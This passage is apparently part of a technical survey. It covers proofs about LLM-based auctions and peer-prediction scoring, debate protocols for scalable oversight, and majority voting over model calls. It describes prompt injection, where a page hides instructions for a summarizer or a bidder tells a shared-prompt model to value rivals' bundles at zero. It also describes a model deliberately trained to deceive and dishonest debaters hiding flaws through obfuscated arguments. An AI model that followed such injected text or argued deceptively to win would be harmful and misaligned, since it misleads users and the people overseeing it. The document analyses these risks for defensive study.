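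The possible gain has a limit. For one bidder, let v(a) be the true value of allocation a, and let v̂(a) be the model's estimate from an honest description, which is within b of v(a) for every allocation. Let R(a) be the total of the other bidders' estimated values, and M the highest R could be. The bidder pays M − R(a), so their net benefit is v(a) + R(a) − M. With the others' reports fixed, the bidder's text can change only which allocation the wrapper chooses. If honesty leads to a and a lie leads to a′, then

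v(a) + R(a) ≥ v̂(a) + R(a) − b ≥ v̂(a′) + R(a′) − b ≥ v(a′) + R(a′) − 2b.

The middle step holds because the wrapper chose a to maximize v̂ + R. A bidder therefore gains at most 2b by lying, which is $30 in Ana's case. This bound holds whatever the others write, so it is an approximate version of the strongest form of incentive compatibility. If the estimates are never negative, an honest bidder also loses at most b by taking part.

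Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, prove a bound of this kind without a language model. Their example is an electricity market that pays households to shift their power use. The planner estimates each household's costs by asking it K times which of two options it prefers. A household can gain by lying at most the error in the estimated cost *difference* between two allocations, which is again 2b if each estimate can be off by b. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves it. The paper derives this formula by assuming that costs are a linear function of known features and that answers follow a standard model of noisy choice. For a language model reading free text, someone would have to measure b, which is difficult because the bidders' true values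 are private.

The wrapper may also fail to find the best allocation. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers restaurants that compete for prominence in a chatbot's recommendations. Fine-tuned models predict how much each restaurant and the user would value a reply. Testing one combination of prominence levels takes many model calls, so the wrapper can only approximate the best combination, both with and without a given restaurant. The paper's bounds on how much a restaurant can gain by lying include both search errors. By the derivation above, errors in the predicted values would add to these bounds.

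### Fewer questions for bidders

An auction of six items has 63 possible bundles, and few bidders could put a price on each. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) gives each bidder a model proxy that asks a few questions, guesses the remaining values and bids on the person's behalf. A classical proxy needed about ten exchanges to reach 75 percent of the highest possible total value. A model proxy that guessed the missing values needed four, and one that also asked an open-ended question needed two. A hybrid that switched to the classical method after ten rounds kept the early advantage and reached similar efficiency in the long run. A language model simulated the bidders, so real people might need more questions.

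These savings come without a guarantee that bidders do best by reporting honestly. Huang and colleagues assume that bidders tell their proxies the truth. In the auction they describe, a bundle's price equals the value the proxy reported for it, so a bidder who understates that value might pay less.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to university courses. A student writes one description, and a model uses it to answer about 300 questions about which of two schedules the student would prefer. In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3 percent, compared with 14.2 percent when students answered 20 questions themselves. The model answered about 72 percent of the questions correctly. The paper proves that accuracy above 50 percent is enough for the student's true values to minimize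 the training error. This theorem covers honest mistakes but not lies. The simulations also gave every course unlimited seats, so no student could gain a place at another's expense.

### Scoring one review against another

Payments for information usually rely on a *proper* scoring rule, under which people maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. One such rule scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who believes rain has a 70 percent chance expects a score of −0.61 for saying 70 percent and −0.76 for saying 90 percent. Wu and Hartline's *ElicitationGPT* (2024) extends proper scoring rules to text by having a model summarize the text and answer questions about it. In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) choose a proper rule whose scores are close to those people give.

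These methods need a reference answer, which opinions often lack. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two diners review a restaurant. A diner who had a good meal expects the other to report "good" with probability 90 percent, and a diner who had a bad meal puts the probability at 60 percent. The wrapper has both figures and uses the first diner's report to predict the second's. The first diner's score is the logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the second diner's actual report.

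A diner who had a bad meal still expects the other diner to write "good", so a bonus for agreement would tempt them to lie. Peer prediction instead scores each report on how well it predicts the other diner's. After a bad meal, writing "bad" scores 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.67 on average, while writing "good" scores 0.6 ln 0.9 + 0.4 ln 0.1 = −0.98. But honesty is only one equilibrium. If both diners always write "good", each scores ln 0.9 = −0.11, above the honest average of −0.37.

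Nobody can list the probability of every possible written review, so *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gets these probabilities from a language model. The method puts the first review in the prompt and adds up the log probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the second. If the first review points out a gap in a proof, a second review that mentions the gap becomes more likely, so the first reviewer earns more than they would for vague praise.

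The theorem assumes that the model predicts well from honest reviews. Let P be the true distribution of the second review given an honest first review, and Q the model's prediction. The assumption is that the average of ln(P/Q), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ε for every honest review. The expected score for honesty is then

Σ P ln Q = Σ P ln P − Σ P ln(P/Q) ≥ Σ P ln P − ε.

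Any other text leads the model to some other prediction Q′. Because the logarithmic rule is proper, Σ P ln Q′ can't exceed Σ P ln P. A reviewer who lies therefore gains at most ε if the other reviewer is careful and honest, which makes honesty an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

Payments must also cover the effort of a careful review. Suppose a careful review costs $20 of effort, a skim costs nothing, and the careful review's extra information raises the expected score by 0.5 points when the model is exact. The wrapper must then pay at least $40 per point to make care worthwhile, and at that rate an ε of 0.1 leaves up to $4 to gain by cheating. But prediction errors add up over a text. An average error of 0.01 per token comes to 4 points over a 400-token review, or $160, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee that care is worthwhile. Lu and colleagues call their assumption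 strong, although in their tests the scores did separate human reviews from model-written ones.

### Scoring the sources of a summary

Search engines increasingly answer questions with a model-written summary of several web pages, which gives the pages' authors a reason to manipulate the summary. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) uses peer prediction to decide which pages to include in the summary, so authors are rewarded with exposure instead of money.

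To score a page, the wrapper has a model summarize *other* pages and split the summary into K claims. Further model calls determine whether each page supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The page earns a point when it takes the same position as another page on the same claim, and loses a point when its position on one claim matches the other page's position on a different claim. The wrapper averages these points. A page that supports every claim matches other pages equally often on the same claim and on different claims, so its expected score is zero and always writing "good" is no longer rewarded.

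Suppose half of the claims are true, and every page takes a position on each. If honest pages support 90 percent of the true claims and 20 percent of the false ones, two honest pages agree 75 percent of the time on the same claim and 50.5 percent of the time on different claims. The expected score is the difference, 0.245. If a random quarter of a page's positions are reversed, its expected score is halved.

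Jiang and colleagues include a page if its score passes a threshold. They prove that, as K grows, honesty becomes at least as good as any other strategy and strictly better than ignoring the facts. This property is called informed truthfulness. With a suitable threshold and enough claims, honesty is also strictly better than any strategy that changes at least a chosen share of the positions. The proofs assume that claims are independent, that pages' errors are independent given the truth, and that the other pages are informative on average. Pages that copy the same mistaken news report violate the second assumption.

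In the example, their formula requires about 6,400 claims to limit the gain from reversing a quarter of the positions to 1 percent of the value of inclusion. An ordinary summary contains far fewer. Making the probability of inclusion rise linearly with the score avoids this requirement, but Jiang and colleagues prefer the threshold because the scores of good and bad pages were clearly separated in their experiments.

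On a set of Google search questions, their summaries gave the correct answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ordinary summaries of the same pages. However, most pages in each set were reliable paraphrases of one reference answer, so they may have agreed more often than independent web pages would. When four added pages contradicted every claim, those pages scored close to zero, while a score based on majority agreement rewarded them.

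### Judging models when beliefs differ

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate models on questions without reference answers. An "expert" model, which can be much weaker than the models being evaluated, predicts model A's answer before and after seeing model B's. B's score is the increase in the log probability the expert assigns to A's actual answer.

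The first theorem assumes a shared prior, meaning all participants and experts agree on how likely each combination of answers is. Honesty is then a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff. If everyone always gave the same answer, seeing one answer wouldn't help predict another, so the scores would be zero. "Honest" here means that a model reports the answer it privately holds, so a mistake that all the models share could still earn a high score.

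Models trained on different data may not share a prior. The second theorem allows each agent's prior to differ, as long as all the priors are independent draws from one population. It also uses a slightly different score that averages the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, honesty is an equilibrium to within ε if the number of experts and the number of participants are each at least

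(16(I + L)/ε) × ln((I + L)/ε + |A|/δ).

Here I limits how much one answer can change the log probability of another, L limits how far two agents' log probabilities can differ, and |A| is the number of possible answers. If I and L are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5 percent, a question with four options needs about 1,500 experts and 1,500 participants. Free-text answers of up to about 1,000 characters need roughly 1.6 million of each. The proof refers to a term with ε² in place of ε, which would make these numbers about ten times larger.

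The main experiments used far fewer models than the second theorem requires, so their success doesn't follow from it. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, which made it less accurate. Training it on the scores, with one tiny expert and four participants, then restored most of the lost accuracy. Both theorems consider one agent lying alone. In one test with four participants, the scores favored deception when at least two were deceptive, although a smaller expert did better in a similar test.

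### Writing to sway the model

The main objection to all these schemes is that participants can write to influence the model instead of reporting what they know. A reviewer can imitate a style that scores well, and a website owner can hide instructions to the summarizer in a page. *ElicitationGPT* treats the model as an oracle for summarizing and answering questions, so its proof doesn't cover text that makes the model misread it.

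The bounds for auctions and reviews cover more than this, because they require accuracy only for honest text and limit the gain from any other text, including text with hidden instructions. But if the model misreads a bidder's plain description, the bidder can still gain up to 2b by rewriting it. The auction bound also depends on keeping each bidder's text in a separate prompt. If one prompt contained every description, a bidder could add an instruction to value all the others' bundles at zero. If the model followed it, that bidder would win everything and pay nothing.

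Huang and colleagues leave strategic writing to future work, but suggest that free text may discourage manipulation because it is hard even to define a profitable lie. This is weak protection against a bidder who can run the same model and try different descriptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people periodically check and correct the models that stand in for advertisers, which could reduce b but doesn't bound it.

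Lu and colleagues have a model rephrase and summarize each review before scoring, to remove differences in style and superficial content. In one version, they also put the reviewed paper's abstract in the prompt, so a review that only repeats the abstract adds nothing to the prediction. Both steps reduce the reward for shallow reviews, but the reviewer's text could mislead the rephrasing model.

As a safeguard, Jiang and colleagues judge each page using claims from a summary that leaves that page out. Their proof still assumes "coherence", meaning that the position the model extracts from a page is the one the page would contribute to a summary. A page could violate this assumption if it appeared to agree with the others during scoring but added a different message to the final summary. Their tests included pages with hidden instructions, but a model had written the pages in advance, and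 such pages are easier to defend against than ones an author keeps revising until they pass.

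## Proofs about debate between two models

Suppose the clinician has found the trials of a cancer drug and asks a model whether the drug prolongs life. The model answers "yes" and gives a 1,000-step argument. Many steps are judgments, such as whether a trial had a serious flaw, so no exact checker exists. Reading every step would take days. The model may also have learned in training to write arguments that persuade people whether or not they are sound.

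*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue against each other while a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each model benefits from exposing the other's errors. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) compares this with the board game Go, where a person who could never find the best moves can still see who won.

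### Completeness and soundness

Let debater A argue for "yes" and debater B for "no". The verifier is a wrapper that runs the debate, puts a few questions to a person, and accepts or rejects A's answer. The proofs treat the person as an oracle. A debate needs two properties:

- *Completeness*: if "yes" is right and A follows the honest strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at least c, whatever B does.
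- *Soundness*: if "no" is right and B follows the honest strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most s, whatever A does.

Here c must be above ½ and s must be below ½. The user can then make mistakes as rare as they like by repeating the debate and taking the majority result. Both properties assume that the debater on the correct side plays honestly, and neither applies if that debater plays badly. They assume nothing about the other debater.

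The 2018 theorem gave both debaters unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest strategy must use only an amount of computation polynomial in the size of the problem, and the verifier must do far less, but the dishonest debater may still have unlimited power.

### Judging one step in a thousand

In the simplest version, all parties agree on a procedure for answering the question, and A writes out every step. Each step must follow from the source documents or from earlier steps. B then names one step as faulty. The verifier looks only at that step and what it relies on. If the step calls for judgment, the verifier asks the person. A wins if the step is valid, and otherwise B wins.

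Suppose A claims in step 412 that a trial assigned patients to treatments at random. B points to step 412, and the clinician reads the relevant passage and finds that doctors chose who got the drug, so A loses. Checking that step takes the clinician two minutes, while checking every step at that rate would take 33 hours.

Suppose A's final answer is wrong. Then at least one of A's steps differs from what the procedure would give. Every step before the first such step is right, so that step doesn't follow from the ones it relies on. B can find it by carrying out the procedure and comparing the results with A's steps. If all of A's steps are right, any step that B names will pass. The honest debater therefore always wins, so c is 1 and s is 0. The person judges at most one step, however long the argument is.

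The reference answer is the one the clinician would reach by judging all 1,000 steps. If that procedure is a poor way to tell whether the drug works, the debate will reproduce its mistakes.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how much of the debate the verifier has to read. If each step is a simple logical operation on two earlier yes-or-no values, reading log₂(number of steps) + 3 bits is enough. For 1,000 steps, this is about 13 bits: ten for the number of the disputed step, one for its value and two for its inputs. For a million steps, it is about 23 bits. The analysis allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

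### When human answers vary

People often disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras therefore also treat each human answer as an independent random draw, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each question. At every step, A states this probability, and a random draw with that probability determines the answer at that step. Each debater supplies a random number for the draw, and the protocol adds the two and keeps the fractional part, so neither debater can control the result alone. B can stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The verifier then asks many people the question and compares their answers with the probability A stated.

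Their example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A leaves out one study and says a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability ¾. If B disputes this, A wins when the share of people who find a clear flaw is close enough to ¾.

Small errors in many stated probabilities could still add up to a wrong answer, so the theorem requires a stability condition. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability for every question by at most ε changes the probability of a final "yes" by at most Kε. Suppose a procedure outputs "yes" only when all 1,000 judgments are "yes", and each judgment is certain to be "yes". Lowering each probability to 99.9 percent lowers the chance of a final "yes" from 100 percent to 37 percent, so K is at least 630. If the procedure instead takes the majority of 1,000 judgments, each with a 90 percent chance of "yes", K is only about 2.3, because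 each probability would have to fall by about 40 points to reverse the result.

Under this condition, the verifier accepts with probability at least 3/5 if the correct answer is "yes" and at most 2/5 if it is "no". The number of human answers needed grows with K², not with the length of the argument. But even when K is 1, the protocol as written collects about 20 million human answers to the disputed question, because it must detect an error of 1/600 in the stated probability. The theorem is useful for showing how this number grows, but nobody could run this version with real people.

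### Flaws that neither debater can find

These debates require A to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when a model can reach the answer quickly. In a *recursive* debate, A avoids this by splitting the main claim into a few smaller claims. B picks one to dispute, A splits that one, and so on until the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

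B now has to pick a false claim without seeing the full argument. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent has almost no way to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix for it.

Suppose, for example, that A claims a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can tell that the claim is false, because a fast test shows that the number isn't prime, though it doesn't reveal the factors. A divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, but no known method can find it in a reasonable time, since repeating the method on smaller and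 smaller ranges would factor the number. If B guesses, it has one chance in ten of being right, and A then splits the chosen range again. After about 300 rounds, B's chance of having guessed right every time is one in 10³⁰⁰, so A wins even though both debaters could tell that its original claim was false.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presents a protocol in which B doesn't have to find the flaw. A, now called the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones, and B, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. A then picks one to pursue and states whether B's probability is too high or too low. If A is right about the direction, it gains in proportion to B's error, and if A is wrong, it loses the same amount. Until the last round, the protocol measures this error by comparing B's estimate for a claim with what B's estimates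 for its parts imply. In the last round, it compares B's estimate with human judgment.

With the 600-digit number, B can state that exactly one of the ten claims is false and give each a 90 percent chance of being true. A can't identify the false one either, so it will probably pick a true one, for which B's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If A splits that range in the same way, the next error is about 1 point. So a dishonest prover can no longer win just because the flaw is hard to find.

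The proof needs an added assumption, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, call ρ-stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each correct answer to a smaller claim changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the main claim is that most of 99 studies support the drug, and 66 of them do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to change to reverse the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 of the 99 support it, one change is enough, and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right has a ρ of 1,000.

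If there are d levels of splitting, an honest prover with a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). For any prover, some estimator can limit the average reward to that amount times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover that is often wrong therefore earns less than one that is right.

Only completeness depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, a dishonest B can undermine it by making many small errors, each too small to earn A much reward. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, but an honest B can still defeat false ones. For mathematical claims, which often need every step to be right, the paper suggests that the debaters supply proofs in Lean.

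The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, so the debate can still go wrong on a particular one. The estimator's strategy is a response to one the prover has already committed to, as in a Stackelberg equilibrium. The proof shows that a good response of limited size exists, but its method for constructing one can't be run because each step requires the right answers. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each split, and this factor is about a billion for ten claims. The July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which had defined stability differently.

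### Picking a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. A splits the claim into parts and states an answer to each. B calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, A loses immediately. Otherwise B picks one part at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

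Suppose A states that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, but most do not. At least 17 of the 66 answers must be false, so one picked at random is false with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 percent. An honest A never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject the claim, and 11 separate debates will expose a false claim with probability above 95 percent.

For an argument with d levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If the verdict on each study depends on 99 smaller judgments, and ρ is at most 4 at both levels, the full argument contains 9,801 of these judgments. A single debate still catches a false claim with probability at least 1/16, so 47 debates are enough to catch it with 95 percent probability.

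These bounds hold for every question, not just on average, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does. The protocol excludes the prime-number argument because the claim that none of ten ranges contains a factor has a ρ of 10.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for answers. The number of answers needed, including those the honest debater works out for itself, grows in proportion to ρᵈ. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right, this gives no real saving over checking every step. The earlier debate about step 412 needed only one human judgment because B worked through the other steps.

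A second debater may be unnecessary if a conclusion would hold despite some wrong answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two models with equal abilities and proper incentives, one of them truthful. They instead have a single model prove its result to the verifier. Suppose the result would stay the same if up to 1 percent of the human answers were wrong. A false result then requires more than 1 percent of the answers to be false, so a random sample of 300 would very probably include a false answer. A further proof, which needs no human judgment, shows that the model processed the answers correctly.

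### What honest play has to include

A debate theorem guarantees the verdict, but many arguments can support the same verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could show that it is unsafe while choosing evidence that also suggests poor maintenance was to blame, a question nobody asked the judge to decide.

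The result covers debates in which human answers vary and a stated probability passes if it is close enough to the true one. The verdict remains reliable for any stated probabilities within that tolerance. Conclusions about the rest of the transcript also require assuming that the debater reports its best estimates and has no aim beyond winning. Winning doesn't ensure this, because a debater can win about as often with slightly slanted estimates.

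Holland and colleagues propose an extra check that compares A's statements with human answers over many rounds. A 100-round check can detect a consistent slant one-tenth as large as a one-round check can, but the verifier has to audit all 100 rounds. The check limits the particular slant they study but doesn't control everything else a transcript might convey.

### What the proofs need from people and training

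The proofs rely heavily on human answers to small questions. Suppose people misjudge one step in 1,000, with independent errors. A correct 1,000-step argument then has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one step that the judge would wrongly reject. If a dishonest B can predict such a step, it wins by naming it. Asking more people helps with random errors but not with a mistake that most people share. In work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave flawed human answers as an open problem. Irving warns that systematic human bias can make even the ideal, fully human-checked procedure unsafe, apart from any problems with training.

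The theorems show that honest play does well, but not that training will produce it. In the plan for doubly-efficient debate, people answer questions only during training. Afterward, the system accepts A's answer unless B objects, so if B has learned to miss errors, A's answers go unchecked. Li and colleagues expect training to be easier when honesty is the best strategy against every opponent than when the estimator must adapt to a particular prover. The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be small, such as 1/4,096 in prover-estimator debate with ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting.

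Finally, the honest strategy has to be feasible to compute. In the proof for debate with varying human answers and K = 1, each honest debater simulates about 50 million human answers at each of the 1,000 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether less accurate predictions of human judgment would be enough. In the recursive protocols, the debaters don't write out the full argument, but an honest A must be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up and find a stable way to split the problem. If the only arguments it can find are unstable, it may lose even when its answer is right.

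## Proofs that voting removes errors

In voting, the wrapper sends a model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. Unlike debate, this doesn't require a second model to look for the faulty step. If a model labels an abstract correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three calls is right 97.2 percent of the time.

The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785, and von Neumann's reliable machine relied on the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement for a choice between two answers. If the votes are independent and each is right with the same probability p above one half, the majority is more likely to be right with a larger (odd) number of voters, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as that number grows. This is because the share of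 right votes settles near p.

### Stopping when one answer leads by k votes

A vote of fixed size can end in a narrow result, which makes the majority less likely to be right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 voters who are each right 70 percent of the time. Before the count, their majority has about a 94 percent chance of being right, but after an 8–6 split the chance is only 84.5 percent.

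*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that avoids narrow margins by calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. To analyze this rule, let p be the chance that a call gives the right answer, and suppose that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer.

Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains a wrong votes, it contains a + k right ones, so its probability is pᵃ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ᵃ. Reversing every vote produces a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever a is. The same ratio therefore holds for the totals over all sequences. Since the vote ends eventually with probability 1, the right answer wins with probability

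1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 90 percent and k = 3, the right answer wins about 99.9 percent of the time. Each call increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1 on average, so when that answer nearly always wins, voting takes about k/(2p − 1) calls. In this example the average is 3.7 calls, not many more than the three that gave 97.2 percent.

### A task with a million steps

Meyerson and colleagues applied the rule to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. MAKER holds a separate vote on each move. Each prompt contains a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the wrapper puts both in the next prompt.

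If p is 99 percent at every step and nobody votes, the model will make about 10,000 errors. With voting, the chance of no error in s steps is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

At k = 3, each step fails about once in 970,000 tries. The expected number of errors in the whole task is slightly more than one, so the chance of finishing without any is about 34 percent. At k = 4, each step fails about once in 96 million tries, and the chance of finishing without an error is about 99 percent. Raising k from 3 to 4 increases the average number of calls from 3.2 million to 4.3 million.

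Each extra vote of lead divides the odds of failure by 99, so it allows a task about 99 times as long with the same reliability. The required k therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. To finish with probability t, k must be at least about

ln(s / ln(1/t)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

A 95 percent chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle requires a lead k of 4 if p is 99 percent, 8 if p is 90 percent, and 42 if p is 60 percent. Reaching these leads takes about 4, 10 and 210 calls per step, respectively.

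Voting works best on very small steps. If one call had to produce 100 moves, its vote would be right only if all 100 were right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, with p at 99 percent and the same 95 percent target, 100 moves per call would about double the total cost, and 1,000 would multiply it by about 17,000.

The calculation assumes that someone has already split the task into steps, that the right answer is more likely than any other at every step, and that the votes on each step are independent. MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error, but the puzzle easily meets the first assumption because its strategy is well known. Ordinary code could produce every move without a model. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle to test whether models can carry out a given plan rather than devise one.

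Most tasks don't come with a list of steps. For example, there is no agreed procedure for deciding from a set of trials whether a drug prolongs life. In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues had models propose ways to split up multiplication problems and vote on the proposals. This adds another possible error, since the models can choose a bad split. The formula also doesn't cover tasks with an unknown number of steps of different kinds.

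Voting also requires a way to tell whether two replies agree. MAKER counts two replies as the same answer only if their moves and positions match exactly. This suits a puzzle but not a paragraph of text. Another model call could decide which paragraphs mean the same thing, but it would make errors too.

### Steps where the model is usually wrong

Suppose the model is 99 percent accurate on every step of the million except one. On that step p = 40 percent, and the other 60 percent of calls all give the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins that step with probability 1/(1 + 1.5ᵏ), which is about 23 percent at k = 3, 16 percent at k = 4 and 2 percent at k = 10, compared with 40 percent for a single call. The chance of completing the whole task is about 8 percent at k = 3, 16 percent at k = 4 and 12 percent at k = 5, and no choice of k raises it above 16 percent.

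*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps like this in a different puzzle, where models gave the wrong answer more than half the time on a few steps and almost never on most others.

Testing a sample of steps is unlikely to reveal the problem, just as a sample of predicted ratings couldn't rule out a few large errors. Meyerson and colleagues suggest estimating p from a relatively small number of steps before running the full task. But if only one of the million steps is bad, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of including it.

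The vote count sometimes shows that the model is unreliable at a step. For a known p, a result of 14–10 is as reliable as 4–0, because only the lead matters. But ten wrong votes would be almost impossible if p were 99 percent, so a 14–10 result suggests that p is much lower at that step. The wrapper could pass such steps to a person. The count doesn't help when the model is consistently wrong. If p is 5 percent, the wrong answer usually wins 4–0, just as the right answer does on an easy step.

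The right answer only needs to be more common than each wrong answer, even if it gets less than half of the votes. Suppose it gets 40 percent and three wrong answers get 20 percent each. The chance that a particular wrong answer ever leads the right one by k votes is (0.2/0.4)ᵏ. At k = 10, the chance of a wrong result is therefore at most 3/1,024, or about 0.3 percent.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether that answer is right or wrong. In its test on a set of math problems, GPT-4.1 mini answered each problem nine times. On 6.6 percent of the problems, it gave the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often. Statistical methods can certify, with a stated error probability, that a given answer is the model's most common one. *CITE* (2026), which presents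 such a method, notes that this guarantee covers the model's distribution of answers, not their correctness.

### Errors with a shared cause

Voters can make the same mistake without influencing one another. Two models may have learned the same false claim from their training data, and any model may misread an ambiguous sentence. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) describes this in a standard way. Let S be all the circumstances that the votes share, and let p(S) be the accuracy of each vote given S. Once S is fixed, the votes are independent.

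As the number of votes grows, the share of right votes approaches p(S). The majority is then almost certain to be right if p(S) is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. If p(S) is never exactly one half, it follows that

limit of majority error = Pr[p(S) < ½].

More votes can't reduce the error below this floor. For repeated calls with the same prompt, S includes the prompt. Even if the calls are independent draws from that prompt's distribution, voting fails on every prompt for which a single wrong answer is more common than the right one.

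The encyclopedia describes this as a tension between independence and competence. Votes are plausibly independent only when everything that influences them in common, such as shared evidence, is held fixed. But some evidence is misleading, and voters who see it are wrong more often than right, so a voter who is right most of the time overall can still fail the theorem's competence condition when the evidence is misleading.

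Suppose a model is 95 percent accurate on nine-tenths of the clinician's abstracts, and the other tenth use an older style. If it is 30 percent accurate on the older abstracts, one call is wrong 11.5 percent of the time, and even unlimited voting reduces that only to 10 percent. If it is 60 percent accurate on them, one call is wrong 8.5 percent of the time, and taking 101 votes per abstract reduces that to about 0.2 percent.

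### How many independent votes a group is worth

A common way to summarize shared errors is an effective number of votes. If each vote has variance σ² and any two have correlation c, the share of right votes among n has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n. With m independent votes, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting these equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

If every pair of votes has correlation c, then n votes are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent ones. When c = 0.1, a thousand votes count as about ten, and for any positive c the effective count never exceeds 1/c. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses an effective count for panels of models. By the formula above, nine votes count as two when c is about 0.44.

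The count describes how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right, as the clinician's two cases show.

| Accuracy on older abstracts | Error of one call | Correlation c | Most independent votes it can be worth | Error with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.5% | 0.37 | 2.7 | 10% |
| 60% | 8.5% | 0.14 | 7.1 | 0% |

In the first case, the effective count makes voting seem much more accurate than it is, because three independent votes with the same average accuracy would be wrong only 3.7 percent of the time. In the second case, it understates the accuracy of voting, because seven independent votes would still make some errors. The clinician would learn more from the share of abstracts on which the model is usually wrong, but measuring that requires reference answers and several calls per abstract.

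Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give a formula for the floor when difficulty varies smoothly. Each voter gets a score that is partly shared and partly its own, both drawn from bell curves, and votes correctly if the score falls below a cutoff. If ρ is the correlation between scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the majority's error approaches

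Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

For voters who are right 80 percent of the time, unlimited voting reduces the error from 20 percent to about 12 percent if ρ is 0.5, and to 0.4 percent if ρ is 0.1. The benefit disappears as ρ approaches 1, and Li and Hai's median estimate for repeated calls to one model was 1.00. ρ is higher than c, the correlation between the votes themselves, so one can't be substituted for the other. Some error remains for every positive ρ only because a bell curve has no limit, so the part the voters share is sometimes bad enough to mislead most of them.

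### Making the votes more independent

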